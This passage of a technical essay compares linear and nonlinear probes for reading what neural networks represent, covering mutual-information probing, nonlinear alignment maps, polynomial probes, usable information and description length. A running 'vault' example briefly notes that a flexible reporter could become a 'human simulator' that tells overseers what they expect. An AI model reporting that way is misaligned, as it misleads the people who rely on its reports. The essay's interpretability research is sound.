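In real language models, the gap almost disappears. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the topic of a news story. On Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% and classifiers trained on the output of sparse coding averaged 95.8%. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, they averaged 92.2% and 92.4%. Linear probes therefore seem to miss very little of what sparse coding finds about properties this prominent.

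Indirect evidence also suggests that language models superpose features heavily. In a toy model by Shi and colleagues, strong superposition makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to a layer's width, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. A fit to openly available language models gave 0.91. But the fit treats tokens as the features and examines overlap only in the last layer, which the model itself reads with a linear map. It doesn't show whether the middle layers, where researchers usually place their probes, store facts too densely for a weighted sum to read. The eight classification tasks don't settle this either, because their test texts resemble the training texts. Interference should harm a probe most on combinations of concepts withheld from training, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that no public benchmark for natural text withholds known combinations.

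## What goes wrong if probes may be nonlinear?

Linear probes can't read the small recurrent networks that store tokens by size, and they may have trouble with layers that pack many features into few dimensions. One remedy is to use whichever probe scores best, linear or not, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Their argument also shows why an unrestricted probe gives no evidence about what a network has worked out.

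### A perfect probe measures the task

Pimentel and colleagues define probing as the estimation of mutual information, the amount by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about a label T, such as a word's part of speech:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the entropy of the label, roughly the average number of bits it takes to specify it, and H(T | R) is the number someone still needs if they already know the activations. Nobody can calculate this second quantity directly, but the average cross-entropy loss of any probe is at least as large as H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, there is no reason to prefer a simple probe.

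The difficulty is that anyone can work out the answer in advance. Pimentel and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. They assume that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, which is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. The activations then determine the sentence, so some function can turn them back into it. Since processing can lose information but never add any,

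information in the sentence ≥ information in the activations ≥ information in the recovered sentence

The recovered sentence is the original one, so all three amounts are equal, and BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does. A perfect probe would measure how well a sentence determines the label, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, in this sense, a probe that finds grammar in the activations is no different from one that learns the task.

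This proof doesn't depend on training. Random vectors would almost certainly all be different too, so a table that assigned a random vector to every sentence would carry as much information as BERT. Alain and Bengio used a hex dump to make the same point about images.

In the vault example, if the predictor's activations preserve the camera's current view and the proposed actions, an unrestricted reporter can recover both and reason from scratch. It can therefore implement any human simulator, whatever the predictor has concluded. It can replace the predictor's inference wherever the input determines the answer, whereas a linear probe can do so only where the pieces of evidence combine by addition.

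Real probes are not perfect, as experiments by Pimentel and colleagues in eleven languages show. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep networks as probes and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's activations also identify the word, so a perfect probe could never do worse with BERT than with fastText. For parts of speech, however, the probes did better with BERT in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. For the grammatical relations between words, the probes did better with BERT in every language, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

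So a real probe's score depends both on how much information the activations contain and on how easily that probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus on ease of extraction, but they don't define it. They add that a definition must involve more than counting a probe's layers, since a network with one hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. Using only linear probes amounts to a crude definition, in which a fact is easy to extract if a weighted sum of the activations can extract it.

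They also object to Hewitt and Liang's preference for probes that are bad at memorising, because memory is a large part of knowing a language. It is, but a researcher who probes a network wants to measure the network's memory, not the probe's. Instead of randomising the labels as Hewitt and Liang do, they keep the real labels and replace the activations, as they did with fastText. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is random.

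### Trees that undo an erasure

The information-preservation argument concerns probes of unlimited power, but Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, found the same problem with an ordinary nonlinear method. Steier asked whether models that predict properties of molecules represent a molecule's structure separately from its composition (which elements it contains and in what proportions).

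Steier fitted a linear regression on 2,000 small organic molecules to predict each activation from the shares of five elements and the number of atoms, then subtracted the predictions from the activations. The remainder had no linear relation to composition. As a check, Steier tested whether probes could use it to predict the average mass of a molecule's atoms, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, had an R² of about −0.003 on all six models. Gradient boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95.

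A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose molecules contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 oxygen atoms equally often, and one activation is the cube of that number. The best straight line through the four values predicts −4.2, 4.6, 13.4 and 22.2. Subtracting these predictions gives:

| Oxygen atoms | Activation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 8 | −5.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.8 |

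The remainder has zero correlation with the number of atoms, so a linear probe on it can do no better than predicting the average. But all four values are different, so a decision tree that splits the range at −4.5, 0 and 4.5 recovers the number every time.

Steier concludes that linear probes measure faithfully after this kind of erasure and that nonlinear ones don't, but this holds only for information that a linear probe could use. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the elements' shares, so the subtraction almost guarantees that ridge regression will score zero, however much the network still represents about composition. The trees were using information that was still in the activations. It would be a mistake to take a high score on the remainder as evidence that the network represents something other than composition. Steier made this mistake at first, when using trees to look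 for structural information.

The linear scores also show a difference between networks that a perfect probe would miss. Steier trained two copies of the PaiNN architecture to predict different properties. A linear probe on the remainder, predicting the gap between two of a molecule's electron energy levels, scored 0.53 on the copy trained to predict that gap and 0.31 on the copy trained to predict energy. If both copies preserve all the information about the molecule, a perfect probe on their full activations would score the same on both.

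### Interventions don't restore the guarantee

Altering a feature can show whether the network uses it, but a probe that passes this test is not always safe to allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test loses its value if the intervention can be arbitrarily complex.

They study a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, the algorithm might check whether x₁ = x₂, store the result, and use it in a later step. The method uses an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. Researchers reserve some of these numbers for the algorithm's stored result and then proceed as follows:

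1. They run the network on two inputs and apply the alignment map to the activations from both.
2. They replace the reserved numbers from the first input with those from the second.
3. They apply the inverse of the map, put the resulting activations back into the network, and let it finish.
4. They compare its output with the algorithm's output on the first input when the stored result comes from the second.

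The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. Training adjusts the map to maximize this accuracy. In most of this work the map is linear, so the reserved numbers are weighted sums of activations, as in a linear probe.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the maps need not be linear, any network that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for that task. The proof also requires some fairly mild assumptions. It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts. No layer may give two inputs the same activations, and every possible answer must be reachable from some activations in each layer. The network also needs enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.

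The proof constructs a map that runs the algorithm itself. Since every input has its own activations, the map can encode each input so that every number in the code identifies the whole input. After the swap, the reserved numbers identify the second input and the spare ones still identify the first. Together these determine what the algorithm would output. The inverse map then returns one of the infinitely many sets of activations from which the network gives that output. The network's later layers only produce a result that the map has already computed.

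Such a map is an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training could find one, so they tested whether it could, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. One task was to decide, given four vectors, whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). On a small network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the trained network, linear maps found the two intermediate results (whether each pair is equal) in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, so they gave no evidence about where the network held these results.

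The other main experiment used the Pythia language models. After a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and another that begins "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training, but nonlinear maps still aligned the algorithm with them, though less accurately than with the untrained models. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't cover these results.

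The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. The most complex map was nearly perfect at every step, even before training. Simpler nonlinear maps became perfect only later. A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model represents the variable linearly, but they can't formally justify the inference. They add that the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that linear maps may also learn the task to some degree. That possibility is worth taking seriously because a linear probe can add up evidence.

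The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may miss whatever a network stores nonlinearly if they allow only linear maps, but can find every algorithm in every network if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

The theorem is less of a problem for the maps researchers actually train, because those have limits. On the task with two pairs, no map could make the network behave as if it stored a copy of x₁. The nonlinear map could fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but not on 1.28 million. On the task with names, the learned map failed on test sentences with names absent from its training. The problem didn't appear on the ordinary test sentences, which were also new but used familiar names. A map that had found the model's own variable for the order of names should work with any names.

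### Probes that don't depend on the coordinates

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proposes a principled choice of probes that are more flexible than linear ones but still restricted. It starts from the idea that a network's individual activations are partly arbitrary. Suppose one model stores two facts as the activations a and b, while another stores them as a + b and a − b and gives the same outputs. A probe that can read only one activation finds a in the first model but not in the second. A linear probe finds it in both, since it can add the second model's two activations and halve the result. The paper argues that the choice of probe shouldn't make the same information seem accessible in one model and inaccessible in the other.

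At the last layer, the possible differences are quite limited. A language model's final scores are a linear function of its last activations. If two models always give the same scores, and neither wastes any dimensions, the last activations h′ of one must be an *affine* function of the other's:

h′ = Mh + c

Here M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The paper therefore requires a family of probes to be affine-invariant, meaning that after any such change of coordinates, each probe has a counterpart in the family that gives the same answers.

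The family of all continuous functions also satisfies this condition, so the paper adds a second one. The family must be a finite-dimensional linear space, which means that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. The paper then proves that every family meeting both conditions, apart from the trivial one that contains only zero, consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Constants have degree 0 and linear probes have degree 1. Quadratic probes, with degree 2, can also multiply pairs of activations. A quadratic family can't include only some of these products. In the example above, the product of the second model's two activations is (a + b)(a − b) = a² − b², so a family that allows products must also allow squares.

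The theorem's definition of a shallow probe excludes probes with a hidden layer, because adding two of them usually requires a wider hidden layer. The argument about symmetry doesn't exclude them, since new weights can absorb any affine change of coordinates if a probe's first step is a set of weighted sums.

The symmetry argument also applies only to the last layer. In the middle of a network, the representations of two models with identical outputs could differ by any invertible function that the next layers undo. If a probe's results had to stay the same despite all such differences, we would be back to measuring mutual information, which invertible functions don't change, and so to the unrestricted probe of Pimentel and colleagues.

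### What polynomial probes gain and lose

Quadratic and higher-degree probes can read some of the facts that linear probes miss. For instance, the squared distance from a point is a quadratic function, so a quadratic probe can detect whether the activations lie within a ball. The weekday circle shows both the gain and its price. A polynomial of degree n can change sign at most 2n times around a circle, which determines how many of the 128 possible sets of days it can separate from the rest:

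| Probe on the circle's two coordinates | Coefficients | Sets of weekdays it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 44 |
| Quadratic | 6 | 114 |
| Cubic | 10 | 128 |

A cubic probe can therefore answer any question about which day it is, including whether it is Monday, Wednesday or Friday. The network may not use most of these sets of days, so the probe's extra successes aren't evidence that the network computed the answers.

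Polynomials help much less with the onion networks that Csordás and colleagues studied. In the toy version, the answer for second place changes three times as the state's strength along a token's direction varies, so a cubic polynomial in that strength can match it. For ninth place, the answer changes 511 times, so the polynomial would need a degree of at least 511.

The number of coefficients also grows quickly. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients, a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million, and a cubic one has about 11.5 billion. Cover's result applies here too, with the products as additional activations. If they are in general position, a full quadratic probe can fit any labels at all on 8.4 million inputs. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* therefore uses low-rank quadratic probes. The simplest kind, with rank 1, multiplies two weighted sums and adds a third:

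score = (u · h + p)(v · h + q) + w · h + b

A rank-1 quadratic probe has only about three times as many parameters as a linear probe, and an affine change of coordinates doesn't alter its form. However, the sum of two rank-1 probes generally has rank 2, so they don't form a linear space either. They do all belong to the linear space of quadratics, unlike probes with a hidden layer.

On a task about agreement between tokens, rank-1 probes had an AUROC 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear probes, across Pythia models of several sizes. This large gain doesn't show that the models had computed whether the tokens agreed. If agreement means that two stored features match, checking it is an equality test, which needs exactly one product of two facts. A rank-1 probe could read the two features separately and compute that product itself.

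### How much nonlinearity is too much?

Minsky and Papert's notion of order limits what a polynomial probe can infer by itself. If a network stores yes-or-no facts along separate directions, a probe of degree n can compute only properties of order n or less from them. The parity of three bits has order three, and the parity of more bits has a higher order. So if a quadratic probe gets the parity of three or more bits right for every combination, the network must have combined some of them already. A polynomial probe of any fixed degree therefore gives a weaker version of the linear probe's guarantee, while an unrestricted probe gives no guarantee.

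A positive result is therefore uninformative if the probe can work out the answer from simpler facts in the activations. Low rank limits how many comparisons a quadratic probe can make and how much it can memorise, but comparing two facts takes only one product, so even a rank-1 probe's success doesn't show that the network compared them. When the answer depends on the interaction of many facts, a quadratic probe's success can still be good evidence that the network computed it.

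When researchers know which two facts matter, they can read each with a linear probe and combine the results themselves, so that the combining step isn't mistaken for something the network did. In Othello, they could read whose disc is on a tile and whose turn it is, then work out the disc's colour.

The owner of the vault often won't know which facts to combine. People judge a scene partly by pairs of cues, for example when they find an open door suspicious only at night. A quadratic probe can reproduce that judgement by combining the two cues itself, even if the predictor represents them separately, and training on the labels can't penalise this. The quadratic probe might well fit the labelled cases better than a linear probe, but its output on an unfamiliar robbery would be weaker evidence of what the predictor had worked out.

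## Where else could the line between reading and inferring be drawn?

The mathematics of polynomial probes gives no reason to draw the line between reading and inferring at any particular degree. Several researchers have looked for a better-justified limit, based for instance on what the rest of the network could do with the activations, or on how much a probe has to learn before it succeeds.

Three earlier examples can test these proposals. In the vault, a linear probe adds up three cues of theft that the predictor stores separately. In Othello, a nonlinear probe gets the colour of a disc by combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is. On the weekday circle, a flexible enough probe can detect whether today is one of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. In each case the network stores everything the answer depends on but apparently never computes the answer, so a perfect criterion would classify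 all three as inference. The restriction to linear probes gets two of them right, because it excludes the probes for disc colour and the weekday set, but it allows the probe for theft.

### What could the next component extract?

Neuroscientists trained probes on brain activity before anyone trained them on artificial networks, and they have had the same dispute about linearity. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) reviews that dispute for machine learning researchers. Neuroscientists call the problem with unrestricted probes "decoding from the retina". Everything a person sees passes through the retina, so a powerful enough probe could identify objects from retinal activity, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects. Many neuroscientists therefore allow only linear probes, arguing that a weighted sum best imitates what a later brain region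 could read.

The objection is that later regions may be able to compute more than a linear probe can. Many of the computations in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its signals, are nonlinear, and so is almost every step from one layer to the next in a language model. A linear probe imitates the weighted sum inside one neuron, while a whole layer can combine many such sums. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the right probe depends on the purpose. There is no reason to limit a probe used only to predict a clinical disorder from brain data, but a probe used to test whether later stages could use a fact should imitate those stages.

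*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a rule. A probe used to estimate how much information a component of a network could extract must have exactly the same architecture as that component. If the component is a final layer that computes weighted sums and a softmax, the matching probe is linear, so Alain and Bengio's argument about the last layer is a special case of the rule. In 2020, Pimentel and Valvoda, with other colleagues, had argued for using whichever probe scores best.

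They tested the principle on attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that can access several words at once. A head has two matrices, K and Q, and gives every pair of words i and j a score based on their activations rᵢ and rⱼ:

score(i, j) = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ)

Pimentel and colleagues trained a probe, starting from random matrices, to recover each sentence's grammatical tree. The probe scores each possible link between two words by multiplying the activations of one by those of the other. A softmax turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the probe gives every possible tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights along its links. A rule that allowed only linear probes would forbid this one because it multiplies activations together, although transformers perform the same operation in every layer.

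They estimate that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits about its tree on average. The attention probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer, which is like narrowing down 2.5 billion equally likely trees to about nine. The figures for two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, were 25.5 and 27.7 bits, while an untrained copy of BERT's architecture did not show the same pattern. A more constrained probe, which used one matrix for both K and Q, recovered only 23 bits, leaving the equivalent of about 290 trees. With a single matrix, "dog" has the same score with "chased" as "chased" has with "dog", although only one of them is the other's parent. An arbitrary restriction on the probe therefore hid information that a real attention head could have used.

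To test whether BERT's own heads use this syntactic information, Pimentel and colleagues replaced the trained probe's weights with the ones that BERT's heads compute. None of the heads produced weights that strongly resembled syntax trees. Each head might still use part of the tree, but the experiment can't establish that. The researchers say that what a component could extract is only an upper bound on what it does extract, and that they don't know how loose the bound is.

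Soundness depends on whether the network does make an inference, not just on whether it could. A transformer's feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, have a hidden layer, so a matching probe has one too. One hidden neuron is enough to add up the theft cues, two are enough to work out the colour of a disc, and three are enough to separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. The principle therefore allows a probe that can make all three inferences, including the two that a linear probe can't. If the probe is matched to the final layer instead, it can make only the inferences that a linear probe can.

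Requiring a probe to match a component of the network also does little to limit memorisation. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a feed-forward block with the common fourfold expansion has about 134 million weights. Hewitt and Liang's much smaller probe, with 1,000 hidden units, could already memorise most of their random labels.

In some systems, the component that uses the activations is even larger. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe captioning systems in which developers keep an image network fixed and train a language model to describe pictures from that network's activations. The language model can be seen as a probe, and they offer it as an extreme case in which the probe learns the task. But the language model is also the component that uses the activations, so the architectural principle would allow a whole language model as the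 probe.

### Information relative to a reader

Probes of different kinds are easier to compare with a common unit. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) provide one by changing the definition of information. Shannon's mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. They replace this reader with one who can use only the functions in some family V, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after this reader sees the activations X is

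H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f\[x](y) that any f in V achieves

where f\[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label y after seeing the activations x. This is the cross-entropy loss of the best probe in the family. If H_V(Y) is the lowest loss possible without the activations, the *usable information* is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every function, the formula reduces to Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a number, with a fixed spread of errors, the formula gives R² multiplied by the number's variance.

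Computation can increase usable information but not Shannon information. An encrypted message contains the same Shannon information as the plain text if the reader has unlimited computing power. A reader limited to ordinary language processing gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Alain and Bengio observed this kind of gain in usable information when they probed successive layers of ResNet-50. Usable information also depends on direction. A reader with limited computing power can easily compute the product of two large primes but, as far as anyone knows, can't recover the primes from the product.

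The three test cases produce the following numbers of bits, if the seven weekdays are equally common and so are the four combinations of whose disc and whose turn:

| Fact, and what the network stores | Uncertainty without the activations | Usable by linear probes | Usable without any limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, from three separate cues | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Colour of a disc, from whose disc and whose turn | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
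| Monday, Wednesday or Friday, from two circle coordinates | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

A linear probe does as well as an unlimited one on the theft, so changing the family of probes doesn't affect that result. But a linear probe recovers none of the one bit of information about a disc's colour that an unlimited probe can recover.

The framework leaves the choice of V to the researcher. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a later paper that uses the framework, calls usable information "observer-relative", which seems right. It measures what a given reader could learn, without implying that the network is such a reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that the result depends on both what the reader can express and its inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to learn.

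That paper also describes a conditional version, which measures how much usable information the activations add to what another variable already provides. With the three cues as that variable, the vault's owner could measure how many more bits about theft a probe gets from the full activations. A positive result would mean that the layer gives the probe more information about theft than the cues do, much as a score above 96.4% would. But a result of zero wouldn't show whether the predictor had added up the cues, because a linear probe can add them up itself.

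All of these quantities are averages, which can hide the case that matters. A pointwise version, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also describes, scores a single case and can be negative. Suppose a thief leaves none of the three cues. The probe's estimate drops from the prior of 10% to 0.12%, so its score for that theft is log₂(0.0012/0.10), or about −6.4 bits. The owner would have done better ignoring the probe in this case, even though it provides 0.34 bits on average.

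### How much does the probe have to learn?

Usable information measures how well the best probe in a family predicts, but not how hard that probe is to find. That probe might need only a few weights and a handful of examples, or it might need an enormous table. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort along with accuracy.

Imagine that someone has to send all the labels to a colleague who already has the activations. If both of them had the same trained probe, each label would cost −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. An accurate and confident probe makes this cost small. But the colleague doesn't have the probe yet, so the sender has to describe it as well:

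total length = bits to describe the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. With the *variational code*, the sender transmits the weights only as precisely as the predictions require, and Voita and Titov's version also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. With the *online code*, the sender transmits only labels, never the weights. The first 0.1% of the labels are sent without a probe, and the sender and receiver then train the same probe on them, from the same starting weights. The sender uses this probe to encode the next labels, up to 0.2% of the data. Both retrain on everything sent so far, continue to 0.4%, and so on. If a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, its predictions soon become good and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

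They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on parts of speech with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a kind known for low selectivity. There were about 950,000 words in the training data. Without a probe, the labels would take roughly 5,100 kilobits. These are the results for the variational code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
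|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six percentage points, but the random labels need more than five times as many bits. In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, so its selectivity is negative, but the description lengths still show that the real labels follow a simpler pattern. The online code gave similar results, with 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones in layer 1. Voita and Titov also found that description length, unlike accuracy, was stable across ten versions of the probe. Researchers therefore have less need to search for a probe size that reveals the difference.

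This detects memorisation clearly better than accuracy does, since the lookup table now counts against the probe. It helps much less with short inferences. Suppose the vault's owner has labels for 1,000 cases. Sending them without the cues would take about 469 bits. With a linear probe on the cues, the labels take about 133 bits. By a standard approximation, each number that training has to determine adds half of log₂ 1,000, about 5 bits, so the three weights and the constant add 20. The total is only 153 bits, so the theft looks easy to extract even though the predictor never inferred it.

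The weekday set also takes few bits to specify. There are only 128 possible sets of days, so once a probe can name the day, specifying one of the sets takes at most 7 more bits. In Othello, the rule that turns "mine" and "yours" into black and white is just as simple, because the model already tracks the discs. Description length correctly indicates that the probe contributed very little in each case, but not whether it contributed the final conclusion. As Ivanova and colleagues put it, the method replaces the question of whether anyone can extract a feature with the question of how easy it is to extract.

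The measure also depends on the amount of data. With more labels, the description of a fixed probe adds less length per label, and the total length per label approaches the loss of the best probe in the family. A very flexible probe with unlimited data would therefore bring back the problem of unrestricted probes.

Description length is much like the complexity penalty that Christiano and colleagues considered for reporters, and their counterexample applies here too. If the owner chose the probe with the shortest total description, they could end up with a human simulator instead of a direct translator.

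### Cheap to access, or in use?

Philosophers of mind have asked a related question about which information a brain or computer represents explicitly. A written word seems explicit because it has a definite place on the page, keeps its meaning when someone moves it, and is immediately available to a reader who knows the language. Kirsh (1990) argues in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* that immediate availability matters most, and that explicitness depends on how quickly a system can get at the information and use it.

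The expression "the fifth root of 3125" and the numeral "5" both refer to the number 5, but the expression is less explicit because a reader has to do arithmetic to get the number from it. The expression is more explicit for someone who has memorised the powers of five and can recall the answer at once. Explicitness therefore depends on the reader, as usable information does, and is a matter of degree, as description length is. A linear probe may also have easier or harder access to a fact than the predictor itself does.

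Kirsh does propose a definite limit. A system must be able to read explicit information in constant time, meaning that reading it takes no longer in some cases than in others. This standard is demanding for language, because longer sentences take longer to understand. It hardly limits probes, because a trained probe of fixed size performs the same number of operations on every input, even if it has millions of hidden neurons. By this standard alone, the theft, the colour and the weekday set would all be explicit.

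According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), Kirsh's account also has a condition linking the information a symbol explicitly encodes to the processes the symbol sets off in constant time. This condition is much closer to what soundness requires. In the vault, each theft cue sets off some process in the predictor that helps to predict the video, but the sum of the cues sets off nothing. The moves Othello-GPT predicts depend on whose disc is on a tile, and the disc's color, black or white, apparently has no separate effect. If a network never uses Monday, Wednesday and Friday as a group, that set isn't explicit either.

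Steiner objects that the emphasis on access confuses what a system can do with what is physically present in it. A system can be able to retrieve information that isn't currently active in it. Some representations inside the visual system may also affect what a person does even though the rest of the mind can't access them, and an account based on general access would wrongly deny that these are explicit. Steiner proposes instead that a system explicitly represents some content at a given moment if a distinct physical structure has the function of carrying that content at that moment. The structure may share some neurons with others, but it can't coincide completely with another structure.

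This definition allows for superposition, since features may overlap as long as something distinguishes them. It also classifies all three test cases as inference, because nothing in the network has the function of carrying the answer. But a structure's function is hard to establish. In a trained network, it requires finding out what later layers do with that structure, which a probe's score doesn't show.

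### The same probe on two networks

The trouble with limits based on a decoder alone is that whether a probe reads or infers depends partly on the network. Suppose predictor A stores the three theft cues as three activations, each 0 or 1. Predictor B has already counted the cues in an earlier layer, and later layers use the count to predict whether the police will arrive. It stores one third of the count in each of three activations. The owner fits the same linear probe to both:

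score = 3.58 × (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − 6.71

When the door has opened and the load has changed but there is no van, predictor A's activations are 1, 1 and 0, and predictor B's are ⅔, ⅔ and ⅔. Both sets add up to 2, and the probe gives a 61% chance of theft for both predictors. Its answers for the two predictors also match in every other possible case. The probe computes the total itself in A, but in B it reads a total that the predictor has already computed and uses.

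The probe is the same weighted sum in A and B, so a rule about decoders must either allow it in both or forbid it in both. Allowing it permits an inference in A, and forbidding it rules out a reading in B. Choosing a more sophisticated family of decoders doesn't avoid this problem.

Usable information and description length also take the activations into account, but they barely distinguish the two predictors. Linear probes get 0.34 bits of usable information from either one. The description length is slightly shorter for predictor B, by about 10 bits over 1,000 cases, because its activations vary along only one direction and training has to determine one weight instead of three.

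Predictor C removes even that difference, because its activations at the layer where the owner attaches the probe are identical to A's. In C, though, a neuron in the next layer adds up the cues, and later layers use the total. Any measure based on the labels and the activations at the probed layer therefore gives the same result for both predictors, although C goes on to reach the conclusion and A never does. The probe on C reaches the answer one layer before C does, so one could say that it is still inferring, but it copies a step that C itself takes, and A has no corresponding step.

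This objection seems to rule out any exact boundary set by the decoder. Distinguishing A from C requires examining the rest of the network, for example by changing the total and checking whether the output responds. Shi and colleagues likewise rank claims about a feature on a scale, where a successful probe supports only claims near the bottom, and claims near the top require experiments that intervene on the feature.

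### What can someone check without understanding the network?

The best reply is that a limit on the decoder can be useful even if it doesn't mark the exact boundary between reading and inferring, because people can check it without understanding the network. Steiner's definition and the criteria of Christiano and colleagues both require knowledge of what the network does with a feature. The vault's owner wants a probe because they lack that knowledge. But they can verify that a probe is linear by looking at its formula, even if the predictor uses concepts that no person shares. If the probe is linear and the answer depends on an interaction between facts, the owner knows that the probe didn't compute the interaction from separate records of those facts.

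The alternatives keep this advantage to different extents. To match a probe to a component, the owner needs only the network's architecture, which its builders know. The owner still has to guess which component would use the fact, and the guess matters a lot because a final layer can do far less than a feed-forward block. Usable information and description length don't require knowing the network's workings either, but estimating them takes labelled cases. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate of usable information is reliable if the family of probes is simple enough, with an error that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. That guarantee holds only for new cases from the same source. An unfamiliar kind of robbery is a different source, so measurements on familiar robberies put no limit on how misleading the probe will be there.

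The limit on what a probe can compute doesn't change with the source. A linear probe still computes one weighted sum when a robber does something nobody has thought of, and a probe with a single product still multiplies only once. This favours using a fixed limit to guard against a probe that does the inference itself, with description length as an additional check for memorisation.

The limit still gives more protection for some questions than for others. It gives little when independent signs add up to the answer, as the theft cues do. Checking the probe more carefully wouldn't help the owner there, because predictors A and C would both pass the check.
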